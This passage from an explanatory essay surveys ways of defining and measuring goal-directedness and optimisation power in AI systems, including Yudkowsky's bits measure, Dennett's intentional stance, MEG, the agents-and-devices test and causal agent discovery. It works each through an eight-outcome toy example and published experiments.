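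The baseline also changes the hybrid's score in the eight-outcome example. If every path is equally likely, the hybrid scores 3 bits in arrangement one and 1.42 in arrangement two. If the baseline is the hybrid's heuristic without its search, which goes left and then chooses at random, the hybrid scores 2 bits in both, since it always finds the best of four outcomes. Full search in arrangement two scores infinitely many bits against this baseline, because the heuristic never reaches the 8. Similarly, if the baseline is a network that gives almost no probability to a winning move, any search that finds the move would look extremely powerful.

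It is even harder to say what would happen if a system were not optimising at all. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) lists several possibilities: the system's matter might be gone, it might be present but inactive, or the system might never have existed. The answer is clearer for an AI system in a box than for evolution or a forest fire.

A commenter on that post suggested replacing the system's output with random noise. This would separate skill from physical power. A paralysed person would not score lower for being unable to raise an arm, since random signals from the brain would not raise it either. Altair objected that random output can be much worse than no output. A car with random controls swerves and hits things, while a car with no driver stays where it is. Measuring against random output would therefore give a system credit for leaving the car parked.

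Demski raised a different problem in an essay that a reader quotes in a comment below *Optimisation Measures*. Suppose a friend who knows the city drives us to the airport. We can't predict the turns, but we expect to arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation, we need to imagine a driver who turns at random, which means ignoring what we know about the friend but keeping everything else we know. We can do this only if we have already decided where the agent is. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

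People also use baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that human observers treat solutions they find obvious as likely by default, so they give a program no credit for reaching them, even if a snail or a chimpanzee never could. This may partly explain why, in 2008, some people thought AI had made no progress.

### Luck, wealth and easy problems

Luck can raise a single score, as with the fixed path's 3 bits in arrangement one, but averaging over many problems removes most of its effect. Yudkowsky also suggests scoring the plan instead of the result, by counting the plans with an expected utility at least as high. Before the arrangement is known, every fixed path has an expected value of 4.5. All eight plans are then at least as good as LLL, so choosing it scores 0 bits.

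A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser either. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a common misuse of p-values. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against an optimiser being present, even though it would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. In the eight-outcome example, an outcome with a value of 7 scores 2 bits but proves that the system is not full search. To infer which system produced a result, we need to know what each candidate would tend to do, as well as the score.

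Wealth raises a person's score in bits of optimisation power because it lets them achieve unlikely goals. A reader asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits. Comparing a rich person with someone who used the same money at random would remove some of the advantage that wealth gives. However, if the aim is to predict how much a system can change the world, it may be a mistake to remove the effect of its money and equipment from the score, because they are relevant to that prediction.

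The score also depends on the problem the system faces. If we add eight worthless outcomes to the eight-outcome example, and the baseline makes all 16 equally likely, every system that still reaches its old outcome gains exactly 1 bit, even though the systems haven't changed. The same dependence appears in games. Based on a rough estimate from its rating, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. With the network as the baseline, a win against an opponent as strong as the full program would score about 17.6 bits, while a win against a beginner whom the network always beats would score 0 bits.

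Bits also do not measure difficulty. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), a commenter compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. We can design one problem of each kind so that a random answer is equally likely to be correct for both, and a correct answer to either then earns the same score. Yet a pocket calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a fast method for solving satisfiability problems in general. Armstrong pointed out that a solution might be 10,000 bits harder to find than a human's and only slightly better, which would be no cause for alarm.

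### Computing cost

The formula contains no term for time or computation, so exhaustive search always gets the maximum score if it finishes. Critics in the same discussion took this as a sign that the measure was useless. Armstrong answered that time and computation still affect the score through the outcome. For example, if someone will destroy an AI system unless it produces something within a year, and the system spends that year on a search it doesn't finish, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

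This answer works if the measure applies to a complete system, including its hardware and deadline. Extending the eight-outcome example to 30 moves gives about a billion paths, so a completed full search would score 30 bits. If the deadline allowed only a million comparisons, the best path found would score about 21 bits on average. A faster computer would raise that score, so the algorithm has no single score of its own.

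According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky argued in a post the following day that measuring intelligence requires dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or by the optimisation that went into building the system. By the first measure, the hybrid scores higher than full search. It gains 1.25 bits above chance from four comparisons, or 0.31 bits each, while full search gains 1.91 bits from eight, or 0.24 each. The stored copy makes no comparisons when it runs, so its score per comparison is undefined unless we include the work of building it.

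### Dividing the credit between heuristic and search

We could find out which part of a system is responsible for its score by changing one part and seeing how far the score falls. Altair suggests doing this in the Game of Life by altering some cells, running the grid again, and locating the optimiser in the cells that ruin the result when altered. He acknowledges that changing cells outside the optimiser can also ruin the result, for example if the change creates a glider in an empty region and the glider destroys the pattern. The optimiser depended on that region being empty, even though the region was not part of it.

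This method does not divide the credit uniquely, even in a system whose parts we can separate cleanly. When the 8 lies on the left, the hybrid's rule of going left first is a good one. The average scores in bits over only those arrangements are as follows.

| First move | Then choosing at random | Then choosing by search |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed first move | 1.09 | 3.00 |
| Always left | 1.36 | 3.00 |

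If we start with random choice and add the heuristic, the score rises by 0.27 bits, and adding search then raises it by another 1.64. If we add search first, it contributes all 1.91 bits and the heuristic adds nothing. The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders. It gives search about 93% of the credit and the heuristic 7%, but the averaging is a convention, and nothing in the system makes one order more correct than the other.

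Neither order accounts for the heuristic's main benefit, which is to reduce the comparisons from eight to four. In a larger problem with a deadline, that reduction could determine whether the search finds a good outcome at all, and the heuristic's share of the credit would rise. Over all 40,320 arrangements, by contrast, adding the heuristic to full search lowers the average from 3.00 to 2.34 bits. The same part can therefore contribute positively, negatively or not at all, depending on the problems and the computation allowed.

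AlphaZero's optimisation power is even harder to divide between its network and its search. The network can run without the search, but the search needs something to suggest moves and evaluate positions. To measure the search separately, an experimenter would have to replace the network with a substitute, such as equal move probabilities and random values. The better the substitute, the less optimisation power would be attributed to the network.

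AlphaZero's network learned from earlier searches, so some of the credit for its heuristic belongs to them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose programmers did the work of creating it once, while the machine itself had to search in every game. The stored copy's builder likewise worked in advance, making 161,280 comparisons, while the hybrid makes four for each problem. Averaged over the problems the copy solves, the builder's comparisons exceed the hybrid's four per problem until the copy has solved 40,320 problems, and fall below four after that.

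## Definitions by how well a goal predicts behaviour

In another family of definitions, an observer assumes that the whole system has a goal, predicts what it will do, and checks how much the assumption improved the prediction. These definitions do not try to separate the contributions of the system's heuristics and its search.

### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the program runs as written and works through its instructions to find the move. From the intentional stance, the observer works out the best move, given the aim of winning and the information the computer has, and expects the computer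 to play it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent's best hope of winning was to treat the machine as a rational player.

These predictions rarely single out one move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit. If there are about thirty legal moves, narrowing them to six provides log₂(30 ÷ 6), or about 2.3 bits, of information compared with guessing at random.

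If a system counts as an optimiser whenever a goal predicts its behaviour, any object seems to qualify. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so the belief and desire add no predictive power. A formal version of the intentional stance therefore has to specify what an observer would predict without the goal.

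Dennett also considers Martians who can predict every particle in a human body and so don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people. If the intentional stance is only a shortcut for observers with limited abilities, then whether something has a goal might depend on who is watching. Dennett accepts that taking the stance is a choice but maintains that its success is an objective fact. The Martians could predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he dials to order shares, but they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

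Dennett thinks that versatile behaviour severely constrains a system's internal structure, even though this account seems to ignore that structure. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. A heating system that also detects when the occupants are shivering, chooses its fuel and checks the draught-proofing would need a much more complicated interior, which would be hard to use for anything else. The stored copy in the eight-outcome example avoids this constraint only because its world is tiny.

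### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description directly states what a system does in response to what it observes. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly reliably. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system act, and updates by Bayes' rule:

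probability of an agent = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

They tested this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time. Each agent description assumes that the triangle's goal is one particular balloon. At every step, the triangle makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over ε because the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is. In a device description, the triangle's move depends only on its last move and the type of square in front of it. This gives 24 situations, and each can have any set of probabilities for the four directions.

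The next table gives the results as negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. A gap of 1 means that the kind of description with the lower number gave the observed path about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
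| Reaching the blue balloon indirectly | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still fit the behaviour much better than the alternative. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system that wasn't aiming for it would have been unlikely to get there.

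The wall-following path might suggest a goal of avoiding walls, but Orseau and colleagues point out that a simple rule, to turn when a wall is in front, explains it without any goal. Their scores can't be used to compare these two explanations, because the only goals on the agents' list were the four balloons. The list also matters for the switching path, where an agent that could never change its goal scored 92.14, worse than the device. The score of 30.30 comes from an agent that could switch goals, with a probability that falls over time.

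The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but giving each of the four directions an equal chance would predict it better than either kind of description, with a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.63. The test therefore shows only which of the two kinds of description predicts a path better, not whether either predicts it well.

Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to familiar systems. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's curved path more easily than a wish to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits the policy network in AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, very well even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants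 to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. Under a definition by internal search, the same network would qualify only if someone found a search inside it.

The general version of the test gives a description that takes ℓ bits to write a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter descriptions count for more. This favours treating the stored copy as an agent, because its table takes 80,640 bits to write out, while the goal "take the path to the highest value on the left" is very short.

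But a short computer program can also work out the best path on the left, and such a program can count as a device. The device description is then only slightly longer than the agent description, by the length of the planning procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions for computation time. This penalty would not count planning time for agent descriptions, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. How often the test classifies a system as an agent would then depend partly on the size of that extra penalty.

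### The agent-or-device test on the five systems

The gridworld formulas also apply to the eight-outcome example if we treat a whole path as one action and give the agent descriptions the single goal of reaching the highest value. The device has no access to the values, so it can only have a fixed tendency to take some paths more often than others. All figures for the example in this section are original calculations.

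Suppose a system faces T arrangements and takes the best path in m of them. Averaging over ε gives

M_g = (1/7)^(T − m) ÷ [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from T. For the device,

M_d = 7! × n₁! × n₂! × … × n₈! ÷ (T + 7)!,

where n₁ to n₈ count how often the system took each path.

For a system that takes the best path in arrangement one, T and m are both 1. M_g is 1/2 and M_d is 1/8, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.80. The next table also gives the probabilities after both arrangements, and after a separate, balanced run of 80. In the balanced run, the 8 lies at the end of each path ten times, and each system spreads its choices as evenly as its rule allows.

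| System | After arrangement one | After both | After a balanced run of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.42 on average | 0.39 on average | above 0.99 |
| Fixed path | 0.80 | 0.46 | below 0.01 |
| Full search | 0.80 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| Hybrid | 0.80 | 0.63 | below 0.01 |
| Stored copy | 0.80 | 0.63 | below 0.01 |

After two arrangements, the ranking looks sensible. The hybrid and the fixed path each found the best outcome once and missed it once. The fixed path scores lower because it took the same route both times, as a device acting out of habit would.

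In the long run, the hybrid looks almost certain to be a device. By then, the device description gives a probability of about one quarter to each of the four paths on the left, the only paths the hybrid takes. The agent description is correct half the time, but when it is wrong, it has spread its probability over seven paths, at least three of which start on the right. If the observer adds a second goal, reaching the highest value on the left, the probability that the hybrid is an agent rises above 0.99. The stored copy's probability rises with it, since the two always act alike.

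The random chooser also looks like an agent. An agent that misses the best path seven times in eight chooses at random, so the agent description fits the random chooser with a single number, ε. The device description must fit seven separate probabilities to make the same prediction. This result depends on the list of devices, and it largely disappears if the list includes one that picks at random. If that device gets half the device weight, the random chooser's probability of being an agent falls to 0.16.

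The result also depends on treating a path as one action. If the observer counts three separate moves, going left three times could easily be a habit, and the probability that the system is an agent after arrangement one is 0.50 instead of 0.80.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than giving every option an equal chance does. This equal-chance baseline is used instead of a list of devices.

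A goal alone does not determine a prediction, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MEG therefore considers every average level of success that is possible. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. The number β stands for the system's competence. At zero all actions are equally likely, at high values the best action is almost certain, and at negative values the system favours bad outcomes. The measure is then

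MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [log p(action) − log(1 ÷ number of options)],

where p(action) is the model's probability for the action that the system took, the sum covers all its decisions, and the average covers the situations it meets and the actions it takes in them.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model has β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2 and so predicts the cheese side with probability 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The score is

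0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 (0.69 nats), the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

Multiplying every utility by the same non-zero number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the MEG score. If β were fixed at 1, multiplying the utilities could change the score. For the mouse that always succeeds, the logarithm of the predicted probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with utilities twice as large, although both describe the same preference. MEG avoids this because halving β cancels the doubling.

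A policy also scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests this property with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. MEG gives the mouse zero for seeking cheese, although it may seem to be doing so perfectly, since wandering about is as good a way of seeking cheese there as any other. The paper treats this result as only a partial answer because zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. Zero still seems right, since nothing the mouse could do would be evidence that it wanted cheese.

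MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system must score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one, provided the observer considers every possible utility function over each. For example, a mouse that can affect whether it eats only through where it ends up must score at least as high for its final position as for eating. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without following the effects of the system's decisions indefinitely.

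### Computing MEG in CliffWorld

The algorithm for a known goal starts with a guess at β. It works backwards from the last decision to find the value of each action to an agent with that β, and converts these values into action probabilities. It then raises β if the real system's average utility is higher than the model's, and lowers β if it is lower. Prediction quality has only one peak as β changes, so repeating these steps leads to the β that predicts best.

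If the observer doesn't know the goal, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights as well as β. This search may not find the best goal, so its result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The system starts in the top left corner, and the goal is the top right corner. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the system up an extra square. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they measured policies that usually take the best action but depart from it at an error rate ε. The results are in nats.

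| Error rate ε | Score for the environment's reward | Score for a learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall towards zero as the error rate increases, except that the score for the environment's reward rises slightly between error rates of 0.8 and 0.9. The paper does not explain this rise. A policy that did slightly worse than chance would produce it, because MEG does not distinguish such a policy from one that did slightly better than chance.

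In the other experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four along the top row and down the far column, which made the task easier.

| Length of goal region | Score for the environment's reward | Score for a learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues expected the scores for the environment's reward to fall, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The scores fall overall but rise between lengths 3 and 4. The scores for the learned goals stay high throughout. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its path better than the environment's reward.

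For the goal of length 1, the learned goal scores 34.3, while the environment's reward scores 37.8. If the neural network can represent the reward, the best learned goal must score at least 37.8, so the algorithm probably did not find the best one.

The scores in the two experiments also differ widely. An optimal policy scores 37.8 for the one-square goal, while a policy with an error rate of only 0.1 scores 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG models an imperfect agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The policies in the experiment ignore how serious a mistake is, so they may step towards the cliff as often as in any other wrong direction. A model with a high β assigns almost no probability to such steps. A similar problem may arise with a hybrid system, since a bad heuristic can make it miss excellent options as often as mediocre ones.

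### MEG on the five systems

Here MEG uses the values in the eight-outcome example as utilities. The scores are in bits, and they would be the same if we counted three moves instead of one choice of path. In the last column, a single value of β has to fit the system's behaviour over all 40,320 arrangements.

| System | Arrangement one | Arrangement two | Arrangement two, signed | All arrangements |
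|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed path | 3.00 | 1.01 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Full search | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Hybrid | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Stored copy | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.22 |

In arrangement two, the fixed path scores three times as much as the hybrid, although it gets the second-worst outcome and the hybrid gets the third-best. A system that reliably gets poor results also counts as goal-directed, because it is predictable. The best-fitting model for the fixed path has a negative β and gives the outcome worth 2 a probability of about one quarter, twice the chance level. The hybrid's outcome, worth 6, is nearer the middle of the range, so even the best-fitting model gives it a probability of only 0.16.

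MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this feature and mention a signed variant, which makes the score negative if the policy does worse than random choice. Like Yudkowsky's measure, the signed variant scores the hybrid above the fixed path. They use the unsigned version for simplicity and say that it fits the aim of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident. One reason to keep both scores in safety work is that a system that reliably steers away from what its designers want could be dangerous, and a score near zero would misdescribe it.

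The difficulty largely disappears when the score is computed over all the arrangements. The fixed path then scores zero, because the values don't help to predict its behaviour, while the hybrid still scores 1.22 bits. The hybrid falls well short of 3 bits because the observer's model doesn't include the rule of always going left first, so the effects of that rule count as noise.

### What the observer has to choose

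MEG depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. If the utility function in the eight-outcome example may depend on the path as well as the value, every system except the random chooser gets the maximum score of 3 bits. The fixed path scores 3 bits in every arrangement because a utility function that gives 1 for LLL and 0 for everything else predicts it perfectly. The hybrid scores 3 bits for a goal that rewards high values but subtracts 100 for going right first.

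Any deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very insightful. The usual remedy is to define the goal only in terms of the actions' effects, but the score will be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on.

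*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related objection about the level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An observer could only tell which by putting the mouse in situations where these goals lead to different actions. For the hybrid, "the highest value" and "the highest value on the left" make the same prediction whenever the 8 is on the left, so an observer would have to test arrangements where the 8 is elsewhere.

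A score is also valid only for the conditions of the test. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and then spend their time in different parts of the environment. A goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions only because it coincides with the real goal there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment might help, but they leave this to future work. They define MEG in an ordinary causal model, in which no variable is specially labelled as a mechanism, and regard this as an advantage over Kenton and colleagues' approach.

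Measuring MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone isn't enough. It may take too much computation for systems with many variables, and the published experiments were small enough to run on a personal laptop.

The measure also treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of two mice that compete for the same cheese and watch each other's moves. One might walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and an observer could recognise this only by modelling what each mouse expects of the other. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In chess, an observer can avoid the problem by testing a program against an opponent with a fixed policy, but the score then applies only to that opponent.

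Like optimisation power, MEG depends on how hard the task is. In a chess position where almost every move wins, a strong player and a weak one would both score close to zero.

### Limited ability and mistaken beliefs

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these causes by estimating a language model's capabilities, then scoring its performance on a scale where 0 is what random actions would achieve and 1 is what full use of those capabilities would achieve. A negative score means that the model did worse than random, and a score above 1 means that the capability estimate was wrong. In the paper's block-stacking environment, a model that measures blocks badly will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of its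 capabilities.

A hybrid system's score depends on what counts as a capability. In the eight-outcome example, the hybrid averages 7.2 and random choice averages 4.5. If the hybrid can compare only four outcomes, no policy could average more than 7.2, and the hybrid scores 1. If it could have compared all eight but didn't, the best possible average is 8 and it scores 2.7 ÷ 3.5, or 0.77. To choose between these scores, an observer has to know whether the system has enough computation to compare all eight outcomes or needs its rule of going left first.

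Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. Dennett's method starts from what a system ought to believe, but a system may act sensibly on a wrong picture of its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigates grids it can see in full. The researchers trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The resulting maps were about 75% accurate before the model began its written reasoning. They usually placed the model and its goal near the right squares but were vague about walls.

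On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on its own map of the grid. More than half of its errors could therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

There are two reasons for caution. Several directions are often equally good in a grid, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck. Across all moves, the decoded maps also predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grids did. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced each blurred position on the map to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and its goal, the maps matched more of the model's moves than the real grids did, but this looser test is also easier to pass.

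The researchers also couldn't show that the model uses the map they decoded. Replacing activations in one layer at a time didn't change its choices, and replacing them in every layer at once changed them only at certain positions in the text. Being able to decode a map is weaker evidence than the interventions on the Sokoban networks, where changing a decoded plan changed the player's route.

The same study found behaviour that the model's official goal did not predict. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who considered only the official goal would count these moves as errors, although they had a consistent direction.

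### Reading goal-directedness from a policy's internals

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a system's policy looks like it came from pursuing some goal, without trying to identify that goal. They compare three ways of producing policies. The first picks a policy at random. The second assigns a random reward to every situation and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible. The third does the same with sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, so doing well requires planning further ahead.

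Their measure is the ratio between a policy's probability under one of these methods and its probability under a less goal-directed one. Calculating the ratio directly would mean considering every possible reward function, so they instead produce equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the ratio is p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a ratio of 4.

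The measure needs an environment where pursuing goals leaves a recognisable pattern. In a single arrangement of the eight-outcome example, random rewards make each of the eight paths equally likely to be the best, so every path has a ratio of exactly 1. Xu and Rivera tested their classifiers on random environments with ten situations and four actions, one of which always leaves the system where it is. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put. Policies that pursued rewards stayed put less often and tended to pass through situations with more options, which other researchers associate with seeking power. The classifiers could distinguish reward-seeking policies from random ones, but not policies pursuing sparse rewards from those pursuing ordinary rewards.

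Xu and Rivera also tested a hybrid system in Taxi, a small game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Some policies used learned tables alone, and others used those tables to guide a tree search of 1,000 iterations. They expected the search to make the policies look more goal-directed. The classifiers rated the two kinds about equally, but with less confidence for the policies that used search. In some versions of the test, adding search lowered the rating. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

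A further check suggests why. They altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi would get stuck in loops, which should have made it look much less goal-directed, but the ratings hardly changed. The classifiers seemed to be measuring how often the taxi stayed in one place, which had distinguished the groups in training but isn't necessarily connected to having a goal.

For language models, Xu and Rivera use activations instead of actions. They further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, as a rough equivalent of sparse rewards. A classifier trained on activations from one set of problems could also separate the copies trained on another set. It placed the ten-token models between the other two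 groups, as expected if it was measuring sparsity.

This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect. The connection with goals is only an analogy, because scoring fewer tokens does not obviously give a model a goal it would otherwise lack. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may have learned features of the training process, and that there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to check them against.

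*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that a related method failed. Up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two simple tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The paper concludes that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so a goal has no single signature to look for. The experiment supports this for raw weights, but it is weaker evidence about activations, which show what a network is computing in a particular situation.

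## Definitions by adaptation to changed consequences

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a system's actual behaviour isn't enough to show whether it pursues a goal. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water past. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

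Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. To apply the definition, an experimenter changes the consequences, gives the system a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether its policy changes. Kenton and colleagues see this as an improvement on the agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so could mistake a rock for an agent.

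### The mouse on the ice

The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

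A causal graph represents a system like this as variables joined by arrows. An arrow means that changing the first variable directly changes the second. The graph here is choice → position → cheese. These three are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial. Each has a matching mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for choice is the mouse's policy, for position it is p, and for cheese it is q.

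A mechanism intervention changes p or q for a long series of trials. The mouse can learn from the early trials, and the experimenter records the policy it settles on. If the experimenter instead lifts the mouse into another square during one later trial, only an object-level variable changes, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

The discovery algorithm needs a list of variables and the results of interventions on them. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the second changes. The next table shows what the mouse should do under four combinations of p and q.

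| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Changing p or q alone reverses the best choice. If the mouse's policy changes accordingly, the algorithm draws arrows from p and q to the policy. These arrows run in the opposite direction to those for a single trial, where the choice comes before the cheese.

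### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse responds to changes in both p and q, but it values its position only as a way of getting the cheese. The algorithm uses two tests to distinguish a goal from a means.

The first test is whether the policy still responds to changes in a variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut that variable's own effects. The experimenter could cut the effects of position by giving the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. Which way the mouse slips then makes no difference to how often it gets cheese, so it stops responding to p, and position fails the test. Getting the cheese has no effects in the graph to cut, so the mouse still responds to q and cheese passes the test.

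The second test is whether the response stops when the action has no effects. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the left or the right at random, whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese now gives the mouse no reason to change its policy, so a mouse that chooses a direction to get the cheese will stop responding to the move. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would keep responding and fail the test.

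If a variable passes both tests, the algorithm labels it a goal and the responding variable a decision. It assigns decisions and goals to the same agent if these links connect them.

### When the algorithm is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies all the decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its goals, and its decisions and goals form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
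- Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the two tests require.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

They think the first assumption is the most likely to exclude cases of interest. For example, if a robot assists a person and shares the person's goal, the algorithm merges the two into one agent.

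Optimal response is probably the hardest assumption for real systems to satisfy, because a system has to learn of the change and then find the best policy for the new conditions. Even an ideal mouse won't respond to every change, since right is still the better choice when q is lowered from 0.9 to 0.6. The experimenter therefore has to find changes that alter the best policy, which is difficult without having some idea of the goal.

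Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds every decision but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The model must include the goal or a variable that leads to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the policy. The available changes must also alter the best policy in a way the system can respond to. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many trials.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

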